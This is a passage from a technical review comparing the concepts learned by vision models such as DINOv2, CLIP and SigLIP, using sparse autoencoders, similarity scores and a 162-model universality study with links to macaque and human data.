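where Z_k(x) is the entry's activation according to model i's encoder, and λR(x) is a penalty that keeps the image from turning into unnatural noise. The search runs separately for each model, producing three images for the same entry. To keep the images plausible, it also holds fixed the strength of each spatial frequency, from broad shading to fine detail, and changes only how the frequencies line up.

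The images for "curves", "crosses", "keypads" and "objects from above" were recognisable in all three models, but DINOv2's versions of simple patterns were larger. Its "curves" entry also responded more strongly to large curves in photographs. For an entry that responds to brown grass, some models' images also contained birds, so the entry may combine grass with the animals often photographed in it, and the name "brown grass" would be incomplete. These examples were selected, so they show that such differences occur but not how common they are.

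Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used image labels to measure how similar an entry's meaning was across networks. They trained a universal sparse autoencoder with 8,192 entries on CLIP's image network, CLIP's text network and a DINO model, using Open Images, a collection of labelled photographs. For each entry and each network, they counted the labels on the 50 examples with the highest activations. If one network's examples have 40 "dog" labels and 10 "grass", and another's have 20 "dog" and 30 "ball", the overlap is the sum of each label's smaller count divided by the sum of each label's larger count, 20 / (40 + 10 + 30) = 0.25. The autoencoder's average overlap was 0.22. Only 45.3% of its entries were ever active in all three networks, while 33.6% were active in two and 17.7% in one.

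Their own method, SPARC, scored 0.80. It adds up the three encoders' outputs, chooses the K largest entries, and makes every network use them. This forces much of the agreement. It also left no entries active in only one or two networks, so SPARC is unsuitable for finding unique concepts. Thasarathan and colleagues' looser method can find them, but an entry may then mean different things in different models.

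The score of 0.22 may underestimate the original dictionary. One of the three networks processes text, and training seems to have gone badly for the DINO model, whose own-code R² was only 0.11, compared with 0.77 for DINOv2 in the original study. Repeating the label test on the original three vision models would be more informative.

### Concepts specific to DINOv2 and SigLIP

To find unique concepts, Thasarathan and colleagues looked for dictionary entries with low firing entropy. Low scores are more useful than high ones. If nearly all of an entry's firings come from one model, the other encoders make little use of it, whereas equal counts do not prove that the three models share a concept.

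DINOv2's examples mostly concern the layout of space:

- Perspective: lines and surfaces that converge towards a vanishing point.
- Depth: groups of objects at different distances, and backgrounds that slope uphill.
- Tilt: scenes angled to the left, with a separate concept for scenes angled to the right.
- Solid shapes: the corners and top faces of box-like objects, and the brims of domes.

SigLIP's examples involve writing. One concept responds to star shapes and to the word "star", or just some of its letters, on a sign or bottle cap. Another responds to musical instruments and printed notes, and a third to the letter C. For each concept, coordinated activation maximisation produced an image containing both the object and printed text. The star concept is the most striking because the shape and the word have only their meaning in common.

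However, these examples are hand-picked, and it's unclear how many other unique concepts fit the same themes. A regression might also predict a scene's tilt from SigLIP's activations even if SigLIP's encoder never uses the tilt entry.

Other work supports the claim that DINO models represent depth, but not the claim that other models don't. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) perturbed the input to see how the concepts in DINO that matter most for estimating depth responded. These concepts fell into three main families, which respond to perspective lines, soft shadows and abrupt changes in fine detail. But *DINOcular* (2026) describes features such as DINOv2's as "strongly semantic but only weakly geometric", citing earlier tests that found limited consistency when the viewpoint changes. Both findings can be true, because a model can recognise converging lines in one photograph without giving the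 same corner of a building similar activations in two photographs taken from different angles.

### Whether training explains the differences

Thasarathan and colleagues attribute DINOv2's geometric concepts to its training, in which it learns to match views of an image and predict hidden patches. They say SigLIP's text concepts are what we would expect from training on images and captions, but neither explanation has been tested.

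DINOv2's training to match views is a weak explanation for its tilt concepts. A concept that responds to scenes angled to the left but not to the right is sensitive to viewpoint, although Thasarathan and colleagues treat the tilt concepts as signs of view invariance. Training that taught DINOv2 to ignore viewpoint should make such concepts less likely. The crops that DINOv2 compares also come from a single photograph, so matching them does not teach the model how an object looks from another side.

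Predicting hidden patches is a better candidate, since knowing where the edges of a road converge helps to fill in a missing piece of road. If this explanation is right, masked autoencoders should have similar concepts for perspective, because they also fill in hidden patches. Adding a masked autoencoder to the comparison would be a simple check.

For SigLIP, the explanation is plausible because a caption for a photograph of a shop sign may well repeat the words on it. But the three models also learned from different images, and SigLIP's images may have contained more writing. A proper test of either explanation would be to train the same architecture on the same images, changing only the objective, and to repeat the training from several random starting points.

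## What training with text adds to a vision model's concepts

SigLIP has single concepts that cover both a thing and its written name, which Thasarathan and colleagues attributed to its training on captions. If captions shape a vision model's concepts, those concepts should resemble the ones in models trained only on text. In *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) looked for this resemblance among 21 encoders, which are networks that turn images or text into vectors.

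### The encoders and their features

| Kind | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text | CLIP, DFN, SigLIP2 | Images with captions, mostly from the web |
| Purely visual | DINOv2 | 142 million images |
| Purely visual | Supervised vision transformer, MambaVision | ImageNet images with category labels |
| Text only | BERT, DeBERTa | Books, Wikipedia and, for DeBERTa, other web text |

Each image-text model has one encoder for images and another for captions. Most of the encoders appear in both base and large sizes. MambaVision is only partly a transformer.

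The main dataset was COCO, a collection of 118,287 photographs of everyday scenes. The image encoders processed the photographs, and the text encoders processed human-written captions of them. Cornet and colleagues repeated the comparison on 61,642 image-caption pairs from LAION, whose captions come from the web, and on 8,189 captioned photographs of flowers.

For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder with K = 32 and eight times as many entries, which they call features, as the layer has coordinates. For a large transformer, this gives 8,192 features per layer. The autoencoders learned from every patch or text token, but the comparison uses one summary vector per image or caption, so each feature has one value for each image-caption pair. They recorded this value before the TopK step, which would set most values to zero.

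### Matching and weighting features

The similarity score is the weighted max pairwise Pearson correlation (wMPPC). To compute it from encoder A to encoder B:

1. Take a feature i of A and correlate its values with those of every feature of B.
2. Keep the highest correlation, ρ_i.
3. Add up feature i's values over the dataset to get its weight, S_i.
4. Average over all of A's features: wMPPC = Σ S_i ρ_i / Σ S_i.

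Suppose A has a "dog" feature with weight 900 and a best correlation of 0.5, and a "yak" feature with weight 100 and a best correlation of 0.1. The plain average of the correlations is 0.3, but the weighted average is 0.46. The matching is greedy, so the score from A to B can differ from the score from B to A.

The weights raise the score because they correlate positively with ρ. For CLIP, with SigLIP2 as the other model, this correlation is 0.36, and the weights' standard deviation is 1.91 times their mean. The weighted average is therefore 0.36 × 1.91 ≈ 0.7 standard deviations of ρ above the unweighted average.

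Two autoencoders trained on the same CLIP image encoder scored 0.585, and shuffling the images reduced this to 0.0125. Scores between different encoders should fall between these two.

### How closely image and text encoders match

The averages for the ten large encoders on COCO, which exclude MambaVision, are as follows.

| Direction | All layers | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Image to image | 0.463 | 0.265 |
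| Text to text | 0.367 | 0.249 |
| Image to text | 0.204 | 0.213 |
| Text to image | 0.168 | 0.173 |

When only the last layer is used, each feature has fewer possible matches, so its best match can't improve. The scores between images and text still remain stable, which means that last-layer features match across modalities better than earlier ones do. Cornet and colleagues conclude that image and text encoders share information mostly in their last layers.

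If training with text makes a vision model's concepts more textual, the image-text models should match BERT best. The last-layer scores on COCO support this in only one direction.

| Image encoder | To BERT, base | To BERT, large | From BERT, base | From BERT, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.268 | 0.203 | 0.180 | 0.183 |
| DFN | 0.223 | 0.199 | 0.184 | 0.179 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.281 | 0.249 | 0.192 | 0.195 |
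| DINOv2 | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.139 | 0.136 |
| Supervised | 0.209 | 0.215 | 0.158 | 0.168 |

Among the large models, DINOv2's features have slightly closer matches in BERT, on average, than CLIP's do. In the other direction, BERT's features have closer matches in the image-text models at both sizes, and the same is true of DeBERTa's. Image-text models may represent more of the distinctions found in BERT but also have many other features that match BERT's poorly and lower the average.

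The purely visual models also score far above the shuffled level, so vision models have much in common with language models even without captions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. For each word, they computed the direction in a language model's activations that most promotes that word. They did the same for each category in 19 vision transformers trained only on ImageNet labels. They then used about 585 category names to fit a rotation from the language directions to the vision directions. To test it, they rotated the language direction for a category left out of the fit and added the result to a vision transformer's activations. That category's score rose above almost all the others. ImageNet's labels don't tell a model which categories are related, so the vision transformers must have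 learned much of how these directions are arranged from the images.

### Features that set image-text models apart

An average over thousands of features can hide a few that depend on text. To find them, Cornet and colleagues score each feature by its comparative sharedness:

Δ_i = S_i × (lowest ρ_i² in group G − highest ρ_i² in group H).

A feature scores high if it matches every model in G well and no model in H.

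They applied this to the features of CLIP's large image encoder. Group G contained the image encoders of SigLIP2 and DFN, and a second autoencoder trained on CLIP itself, which helps to exclude features that only one training run happened to find. Group H contained DINOv2, MambaVision and the supervised transformer. Among the 81 features with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, they found these kinds:

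- Children of a particular age in a particular situation, such as a birthday party or brushing their teeth.
- Pets doing unusual things, such as wearing a tie or sitting on a laptop.
- Rooms, for instance bathrooms, whether the picture shows the sink, the toilet or the bath.
- Vehicles, for instance high-speed, freight and steam trains together.
- Old photographs, but not recent artistic ones in black and white.
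- Parts of the world, through African animals or Italian dishes.
- Things people ride, including horses, skis, bicycles, surfboards and jet skis.

Features for zebras alone or pizza alone did not score high. The image-text models seem to differ mainly in their broader groupings. The earlier study *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the geographical examples. It reports a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and Brazilian celebrations, but no comparable country features in DINOv2.

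However, matching single features is a poor way to test whether a model has a broad grouping. If DINOv2 has separate features for high-speed, freight and steam trains, each would only partly match CLIP's broader "train" feature, like the separate ear and snout concepts in Kondapaneni and colleagues' example. A regression like theirs would show whether DINOv2's activations already contain the grouping.

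The ranking also has no cut-off for calling a feature specific to image-text models. A feature with weight 100 and correlations of 0.5 in G and 0.3 in H scores 16. One with weight 1,000 and correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 scores higher, at 19.6, even though the two groups share it almost equally.

### Whether these features are textual

Cornet and colleagues then repeated the ranking with BERT and DeBERTa as group G. The top 81 features again included children in specific situations, pets, rooms, vehicles and old photographs. They conclude that the features specific to image-text models are textual. Their categories for this second ranking do not include parts of the world or things people ride, although things people ride was their clearest example of a concept based on language.

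Only 16 features appear in both top-81 lists, compared with about 0.8 expected for two random selections of this size. Random selection is too low a baseline, because both rankings use the same weights and subtract the same match with the purely visual models. A heavily weighted feature with no good match in those models can rank high in both lists, even if its matches with BERT and SigLIP2 are unrelated. Shuffling only the correlations with the text encoders would give a fairer baseline.

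The overlap is evidence that some of these features have textual counterparts, but not that all of them do. The remaining 65 might fall just below the cut-off in the text ranking or have no close match in BERT. Counting how many of the original 81 match BERT better than they match any purely visual model would answer the question directly.

A match with BERT also depends on what the caption writers mentioned. BERT can respond to old photographs only because someone described them as old or black and white. The match therefore shows that CLIP distinguishes images by a property that captions also describe, but not that the feature is about language. For example, the "things people ride" feature could partly reflect the posture of a person on top of something.

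### Captions, training data and scale

The large image encoders in this comparison have about 300 million parameters each, except MambaVision, which has 227 million. Their training data and objectives differ much more. DFN was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, and MambaVision on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A model trained on many images of birthday parties and cluttered bathrooms might form concepts for them without captions. BERT was trained without images, so its matches with CLIP cannot come from shared photographs. But a vision model could still learn the distinctions that captions make from a varied collection of photographs.

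To remove the difference in data, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO with the same Base-size architecture on the same 10 million images for 20 epochs. Linear classifiers reached similar ImageNet accuracy with both, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. The researchers then looked for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were close only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or some writing, while those close only in DINO tended to share colours or style. CLIP was also much better at distinguishing car models (74.7% against 54.1%).

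Captions therefore change what a model represents even when the images are the same. But CLIP and DINO have entirely different training objectives, and similarities between images do not show which concepts changed. The controlled comparison of SimCLR, SLIP and CLIP in Mahner and colleagues' study better isolates the effect of captions, because SimCLR is also contrastive but uses only images.

Some language-like structure can also arise without captions. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed 1,481 words and names and 80 invented words on 96 photographs. For each word, they took the activation for a photograph with the word on it, subtracted the activation for the same photograph with scrambled lettering, and averaged the differences across photographs. They then checked whether a country's ten nearest neighbours included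 its capital, and whether a word's included a synonym.

| Model | Training | Capital found | Synonym found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | Images only | 60% | 10% |
| DINOv3-H | Images only | 60% | 6% |
| CLIP, base | Images and captions | 55% | 20% |
| SigLIP2, base | Images and captions | 18% | 6% |
| DINOv2, giant | Images only | 0% | 1% |
| Untrained transformer | None | 2% | 1% |

The two largest DINOv3 models evidently learned relations between words from writing in their training images. The 7B model has roughly 80 times as many parameters as the base CLIP, and the base DINOv3 found no capitals, so captions still make a large difference at a given model size. These results concern printed words, not groupings such as rooms or vehicles, but a concept that image-text models have and DINOv2 lacks may also appear in a larger model trained only on images.

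### Image and text concepts inside CLIP and SigLIP

CLIP and SigLIP place images and captions in the same space, so researchers can use a single autoencoder to look for concepts that respond to both. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) did this for four models, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Nearly all of the total activation came from concepts that respond almost exclusively to one type of input, either images or captions.

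They attribute part of this separation to the autoencoder. For example, suppose pictures of dogs score 0.5 on a "dog" entry and captions about dogs score 0.3, because images in general score slightly higher on it. If an entry needs 0.4 to pass the sparsity step, "dog" will fire only for images, even though it distinguishes dogs equally well in captions. Cornet and colleagues avoid this problem by recording features before that step.

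Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, added a small term to the training loss that rewards similar codes for an image and its caption. In six CLIP and SigLIP models, most concepts then responded to both images and text. These included colours, objects and actions. Image-only concepts included signs of poor cropping, and text-only concepts included patterns in names. Removing the single-modality concepts changed the models' scores for matching images with captions by about 0.02 or less in five of the six models, and by 0.125 in the smallest CLIP.

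The extra term favours joint concepts by design, but in synthetic data where the two modalities had no identical concept vectors, it did not affect how well the autoencoder recovered the true concepts. This result makes it more likely that the joint concepts are real, and that the first study's autoencoders split many of them by modality.

### Concepts shared across modalities

A concept that only CLIP has among the vision models compared may still be shared with a language model such as BERT. If so, it is unlikely to be an accident of CLIP's training. It is still evidence against the idea that today's vision models all have the same concepts, and it suggests that the training signal partly determines which other models a vision model resembles.

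The resemblance to language models varies with the images, as the last-layer scores from CLIP's large image encoder to three other encoders show.

| Matched with | COCO | LAION | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2's image encoder | 0.278 | 0.228 | 0.418 |
| DINOv2 | 0.208 | 0.129 | 0.317 |
| BERT | 0.203 | 0.158 | 0.093 |

On everyday photographs, CLIP's features match a language model's features about as well as they match DINOv2's. On flowers, the match with BERT is less than a third as good as the match with DINOv2. Cornet and colleagues suggest this is because the flower captions fit their images less well. Vision and language models may also represent the kind of scene in a picture similarly, but not the finer visual differences that captions leave out. In that case, they would converge only on fairly broad concepts.

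## Which concepts recur across 162 vision models

Cornet and colleagues compared 21 encoders, and most of the other concept studies compared two to four. With so few networks, an apparent difference between training paradigms may just be a difference between two particular models. Mahner and colleagues compared 162 models, but described each one by only 50 broad concepts, which they call dimensions.

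The set contains 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (which mix information between patches without attention) and 3 hybrids. Of the transformers, 30 had supervised training, 17 learned from images with text, and only 4 learned from images alone (the original DINO and three SimCLR models). The set includes no masked autoencoder, DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP, so the results do not directly cover several models discussed so far. The 22,248 photographs come from THINGS, a database of everyday objects, with 12 for each of 1,854 categories.

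### From similarities to dimensions

For each model, Mahner and colleagues turn the distance d between two images' activations into a similarity:

S_ij = exp(−d² / 2σ²).

The width σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. It was chosen separately for each model, usually at 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance between images. With σ at half the median, two images have a similarity of 0.61 at half the median distance, 0.14 at the median distance, and 0.01 at one and a half times the median distance. The matrix S therefore mostly records which images are fairly close together and contains little information about how far apart the others are.

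They then factorise S into WWᵀ. Take three images and two of W's 50 columns, one for food and one for round things.

| | Food | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Salad | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0 | 0.9 |

The pizza's similarity to the salad is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, all from the food dimension, and its similarity to the wheel is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, all from the roundness dimension. The salad and the wheel have a similarity of 0. Weights cannot be negative, so one dimension cannot cancel another's contribution to a similarity. This tends to make each dimension interpretable on its own.

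The factorisation depends on its random starting point, so they ran it five times per model and kept the solution closest to the others. They also chose to use 50 dimensions. The ranking of models by average universality was nearly the same with 10, 30 or 100 dimensions (correlations of at least 0.93), though it agreed less well with 200. Because 50 dimensions have to cover 1,854 categories, the study deals with broad concepts such as "food" and provides little information about narrow ones such as "bolts".

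### Scoring universality

Mahner and colleagues match the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and correct the squared cosines for chance, using the same rescaling as Gröger and colleagues. They repeat the matching for 1,000 shuffles of the images and take the 95th percentile of each dimension's scores as its threshold. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score over the other 161 models.

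One-to-one matching and greedy matching gave similar universality scores. The scores correlated at 0.978, and those from greedy matching were only 0.012 higher on average, even though 43% of a model's dimensions were never the best match for anything in the other model under greedy matching.

Universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54 across all 8,100 dimensions. Two factorisations of the same model agree at a median of 0.84, which is a practical ceiling, and the most universal dimension reaches 64% of it. These factorisations differ only in their starting point. Mahner and colleagues point out that retraining the model from scratch would probably lower the ceiling, which would put the most universal dimensions closer to it.

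The average is much lower, and the baselines help to interpret it.

| Source of the dimensions | Scored against | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| The 162 models | One another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | The 162 models | 0.047 |
| Main components of the raw pixels | The 162 models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | The 162 models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | One another | 0.223 |

Trained models share much more than the pixels alone would produce. But untrained networks also share dimensions with one another, and their average universality score is about as high as that of trained models. Some of the similarity evidently comes from passing the same photographs through any network, trained or not. Training replaces these dimensions with different ones, some of which are also shared across models. A high universality score alone therefore doesn't show that models have learned the same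 facts about the world.

Universality is a matter of degree, with no cut-off at which a dimension counts as universal. Mahner and colleagues call dimensions at the upper end of the scale "universal" and those at the lower end "model-specific", but the second term can mislead. Only 19 of the 162 models learned from images with text. If all 19 had exactly the same dimension and no other model had anything like it, its universality would be 18/161 = 0.11, well below average. It would look model-specific even though every model trained on images with text had it.

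### What the most universal dimensions respond to

To find out what the dimensions represent, Mahner and colleagues grouped similar ones and picked 1,059 representatives. Online raters saw the 64 images with the highest weights on a dimension, at most one per category, and said whether these shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither. After an attention check, 432 raters remained.

The raters found no common thread in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% had a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance. The proportion with only a shared appearance was about the same at all levels of universality.

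Individual labels are uncertain, since two halves of the raters picked the same majority label in only 57% of splits. The display may also have made narrow dimensions harder to interpret. A dimension that responded only to the 12 photographs of a single animal would have appeared as one picture of that animal and 63 of other things. An unreadable dimension could also be an accident of the factorisation, since agreement between repeated runs was as low as 0.23. However, agreement was 0.75 or more for three-quarters of the dimensions, so instability is unlikely to explain most of the low universality scores.

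Category consistency, a measure that needs no raters, gives similar results. It is the fraction of the variation in a dimension's weights that lies between object categories rather than within them. For example, if two dog photographs have weights of 4 and 2 and two car photographs have weights of 2 and 0, the category averages are 3 and 1. The squared deviations from the overall average of 2 add up to 8, and the category averages account for 4 of that, so category consistency is 0.5. Random weights would score about 0.08 on the THINGS images.

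Category consistency correlated with universality at 0.63. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between categories, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% was within them. The figure's caption describes both percentages as variation within categories. This must be a mistake for the 78%, because it would make the most universal dimensions the less consistent ones and imply a negative correlation.

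The more universal dimensions tend to be visual as well as conceptual. Plants, for instance, are a category, but photographs of them are also mostly green and taken outdoors. When Mahner and colleagues tried to predict the dimensions from simple image statistics such as brightness, contrast and edges, how well they succeeded was unrelated to universality. But when they had language models describe the same grids of images and scored the descriptions, universality correlated with semantic content at 0.64 and with visual content at 0.40. The visual properties in those descriptions include shape and background, which the simple statistics mostly miss.

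The emphasis on categories could also come from the penultimate layer, which feeds directly into a classifier in many of these models. Mahner and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at three earlier points, each given as a fraction of the network's depth. Semantic content here means the share of raters who saw a common concept.

| Depth | Average universality | Correlation between universality and semantic content |
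|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.377 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.349 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.48 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.196 | 0.61 |

Universality falls with depth, which fits what Vielhaben and colleagues found with clusters, and this time the score corrects for chance. Within a late layer, the most widely shared dimensions are mostly about categories, but models agree most in early layers, where raters saw a purely semantic concept in only 3% of dimensions.

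### Architecture, objective and data

Mahner and colleagues then averaged each model's 50 scores and compared groups of models that differ in one respect. ω² estimates the fraction of the variation between models that is associated with the grouping, and g is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Difference between groups | Models | Size of effect | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
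| Architecture | 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-Mixers, 3 hybrids | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Training task (Taskonomy) | 23 ResNet-50s | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other training without labels | 10 ResNet-50s | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| SimCLR, SLIP or CLIP | 9 vision transformers | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet with 1,000 or about 21,000 categories | 6 and 6, matched by architecture | g = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

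Only the Taskonomy result is statistically significant. Taskonomy provides images of indoor scenes with targets for many tasks, so the same network can learn different tasks from the same images. This makes it the study's cleanest test of the training task, and the task clearly mattered. Object and scene classification gave the most universal dimensions, followed by 3D tasks, geometric tasks and 2D tasks such as removing noise. All the Taskonomy models scored low, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, probably because their training was narrow.

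Most of the other results are too imprecise to show that a factor has no effect. The correction for multiple testing multiplies each p-value by five, the number of comparisons in the first version of Mahner and colleagues' paper. Before correction, the p-value for contrastive training was about 0.013, and the difference was very large, at 1.76 standard deviations. For architecture, the 95% confidence interval for ω² runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so architecture could account for more than a quarter of the variation.

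Only the comparison of SimCLR, SLIP and CLIP isolates the effect of captions. All nine transformers were trained on YFCC15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, with three model sizes per objective. SimCLR ignores the captions and learns to match altered views of the same image, and SLIP combines this task with CLIP's. CLIP's dimensions were the least universal, but the difference was not significant. With only three models per objective, the effect size (ω²) had to reach about 0.69 to be significant after correction. The estimate of 0.38 is compatible with anything from no effect to a large one. If the difference is real, learning from captions alone makes a model's concepts less widely shared, and adding the view-matching task undoes this.

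The evidence on training data is mixed. Seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different web datasets had universality scores closer together than those of random groups of seven from the whole set (p = 0.009). Changing the web dataset therefore matters less than changing everything at once, though it may still have an effect. In an extra test of four versions of one older convolutional network, the version trained only on faces scored 0.056, the one trained on scenes 0.086, and the two trained on varied objects 0.102 and 0.106. Diverse images may therefore increase universality, but there was only one model per dataset and the datasets also differed in size.

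Even a precise null result would leave the main question about training paradigms open, because these comparisons measure how widely a model's dimensions are shared, not which models share them. Suppose 81 models were trained on labels and 81 on captions, and each model had exactly the same dimensions as the others in its group and none in common with the other group. Each model would match 80 of the other 161 perfectly, so every model would have a universality of 0.50. The training objective would then have no effect on universality, even though it determined every concept the models learned.

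The actual set of models is less balanced, so a small group with its own concepts should score lower, which would fit CLIP's lower score. Mahner and colleagues recomputed universality using only models from other architecture classes, and the new scores still correlated with the originals at 0.83. Recomputing it using only models with other training objectives would directly test whether the universal dimensions recur across training paradigms.

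### Accuracy, size and the growth of sharing

Better and larger models in this set don't have more universal dimensions, so the set doesn't support the idea that models share more as they become more capable. Average universality had a rank correlation of −0.04 with ImageNet accuracy over the 101 models with a reported accuracy, and a correlation of 0.08 with the number of parameters over all 162.

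This is stronger evidence against the growth version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis than it may first seem. If strong models agreed with one another and weak ones agreed with no other models, as Huh and colleagues found using neighbour overlap, strong models would still have higher averages. Including matches with weak models in the average would weaken this trend but not remove it. Universality is also closely related to similarity between whole representations, since its ranking of models correlates at 0.89 with a ranking by CKA.

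A weak upward trend remains possible. Treating the models as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.23 to 0.16 for accuracy and from −0.07 to 0.23 for size. Differences in training can also hide an effect of size. The 25 Taskonomy networks, for example, have the same architecture as many better-trained ResNet-50s but much lower universality. Comparing small, base and large versions of the same transformer would be a cleaner test, and the set contains several such series. ImageNet accuracy also measures only one skill, whereas Huh and colleagues counted how many of 19 tasks a model could solve.

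The fixed number of dimensions also limits the null result to broad concepts. A larger model may distinguish many more breeds, tools and materials than a smaller one, and may share those distinctions with other large models, but a summary in 50 dimensions would merge most of them.

The other limit is the range of models, since convergence might begin only at a larger scale. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 would be natural additions because both were trained at a larger scale than most of the set, DINOv3 on images alone and SigLIP 2 on images with text. Mahner and colleagues have released their code and all 162 sets of dimensions, so adding a model requires only its activations for the same photographs. A useful test for convergence would be whether DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 match each other better than DINO and the original CLIP do.

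### Macaque recordings and human judgments

If training paradigm, accuracy and size don't explain which dimensions recur, the cause may be the visual world. Mahner and colleagues reason that biological vision should then share the universal dimensions, because it develops in the same world.

The first test uses recordings from two macaques that saw the same 22,248 photographs. They come from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. For each model, a regression predicted the activity at 298 recording sites from the model's 50 dimensions. Models with more universal dimensions predicted this activity better, with a correlation of 0.74.

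The second test uses about 4.6 million judgments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. A model's prediction is the object left over after pairing the two that are most similar in its representation. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The models' accuracy correlated with their universality at 0.76.

Correlations across models could simply reflect the difference between well-trained models and poor ones, such as those trained on Taskonomy. Comparing dimensions within each model avoids this problem. Models predicted 42% of the human choices using only their 25 most universal dimensions, and 37% using the other 25. The five-point difference is modest, but accuracy with the universal dimensions is roughly twice as far above guessing. These dimensions also predicted macaque activity better.

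Object categories do not fully explain the link. When the researchers removed the effect of each model's average category consistency, the correlation with human judgments fell from 0.76 to 0.58, while the correlation with macaque activity hardly changed. Untrained networks that shared more dimensions with other untrained networks also predicted human choices better (a correlation of 0.67), though these predictions were barely better than guessing. Macaque activity showed no such relation (0.06). Part of the link with behaviour may therefore come from the images rather than from what the models learned.

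Mahner and colleagues also tested nine models that another team had trained further to match human similarity judgments. The models' average universality was 0.258, up from 0.203 for the original versions, and eight of the nine scored higher. The score measures agreement with the 162 reference models, so the nine became more like those models, not just more like one another. This makes it more plausible that people and vision models share some organisation of objects, although a small gain in nine models doesn't show why they share it.

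In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) measured universality differently and also used human brain scans. They split each layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For each component, they used regression to predict its values from each of the other networks in turn, and took the median correlation as its universality. They then predicted the same values from brain scans of eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs. The table below gives essentially their results, and its last column removes the influence of a component's position in the order.

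| Networks | Correlation between universality and similarity to the brain | With position held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s with different random starts | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 architectures trained on ImageNet | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 ResNet-50s trained on different tasks | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The correlation is highest for the untrained networks, so it does not by itself show that networks learn what brains learn. Chen and Bonner rely instead on the level of similarity to brain activity, which was much higher for the most universal components of trained networks than for those of untrained ones. They also report that a network can be cut down to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain.

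In every set of trained networks, most components had universality scores near zero, even when the networks differed only in their random initialization. A component that other networks lack is therefore not necessarily a product of its network's training paradigm. However, Chen and Bonner kept all components, including those along which activations hardly vary, and many of these may be mostly noise.

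The two studies support each other, but they are not fully independent, since Bonner is an author of both. They use mostly older networks and still photographs, so they show a link between shared concepts and biological vision only for recognising everyday objects and scenes.

### Whether universal concepts are more important

Mahner and colleagues measure a dimension's importance by removing its column from W and checking how much worse WWᵀ fits the similarity matrix. The median correlation between importance and universality within a model was only 0.08, so a model's least universal dimensions contribute about as much to its similarities as its most universal ones. Thasarathan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the concepts their three models share most also tend to be the most important, with a correlation of 0.63 between co-firing and energy.

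Of the two measures of importance, energy measures how much a concept contributes to rebuilding the activations, and the removal test measures how much it helps tell images apart. A concept that was equally strong in every image would have high energy, but it would shift all the activations by the same amount. The distances between images would not change, so the concept would add nothing to the similarities that Mahner and colleagues' measure depends on.

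The way each study measures sharing probably matters more. Both kinds of importance tend to be higher for broad concepts. Removing a dimension that has a weight of 1 on 100 images changes 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries of the reconstructed similarity matrix, while removing one that has the same weight on 10 images changes only 100. Broad concepts also tend to have more co-fires, so a positive correlation between importance and sharing is partly built into the three-model result. This does not apply to the other result, because universality does not automatically rise with breadth: the squared cosine ignores scale, and the permutation null corrects for dense dimensions.

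Chen and Bonner's results suggest another reason for the conflict. Activations tended to vary a lot along their universal components, which would favour Thasarathan and colleagues' conclusion. But Chen and Bonner also included very weak components that no other network could predict, whereas an analysis limited to 50 dimensions per model can include only fairly strong ones. Universality could distinguish strong patterns from negligible ones but be unrelated to importance among the strong patterns.

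The 162-model result means that the common core doesn't dominate how a typical model arranges images, at least at this level of detail. The dimensions outside the core contribute as much to this arrangement, even though people can rarely say what they represent.

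## How methods can misclassify concepts as shared or unique

A method can misclassify one shared concept as two unique ones if it stores the concept in two places. It can also miss a unique concept because its training favours shared ones. Both errors occur in dictionaries trained on several models at once. Other errors affect any method that extracts concepts, since even two dictionaries for the same model differ in many entries.

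### Translation and concept consistency

Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish two properties that studies of shared dictionaries often treat as the same. Here x_i is model i's activation for an image, E_i is the encoder that turns it into a code, and D_j is the decoder that rebuilds model j's activation from a code.

- Translation: D_j(E_i(x_i)) ≈ x_j, so model i's code rebuilds model j's activation.
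- Concept consistency: E_i(x_i) ≈ E_j(x_j), so the same entries are active, at the same strengths, in both models' codes.

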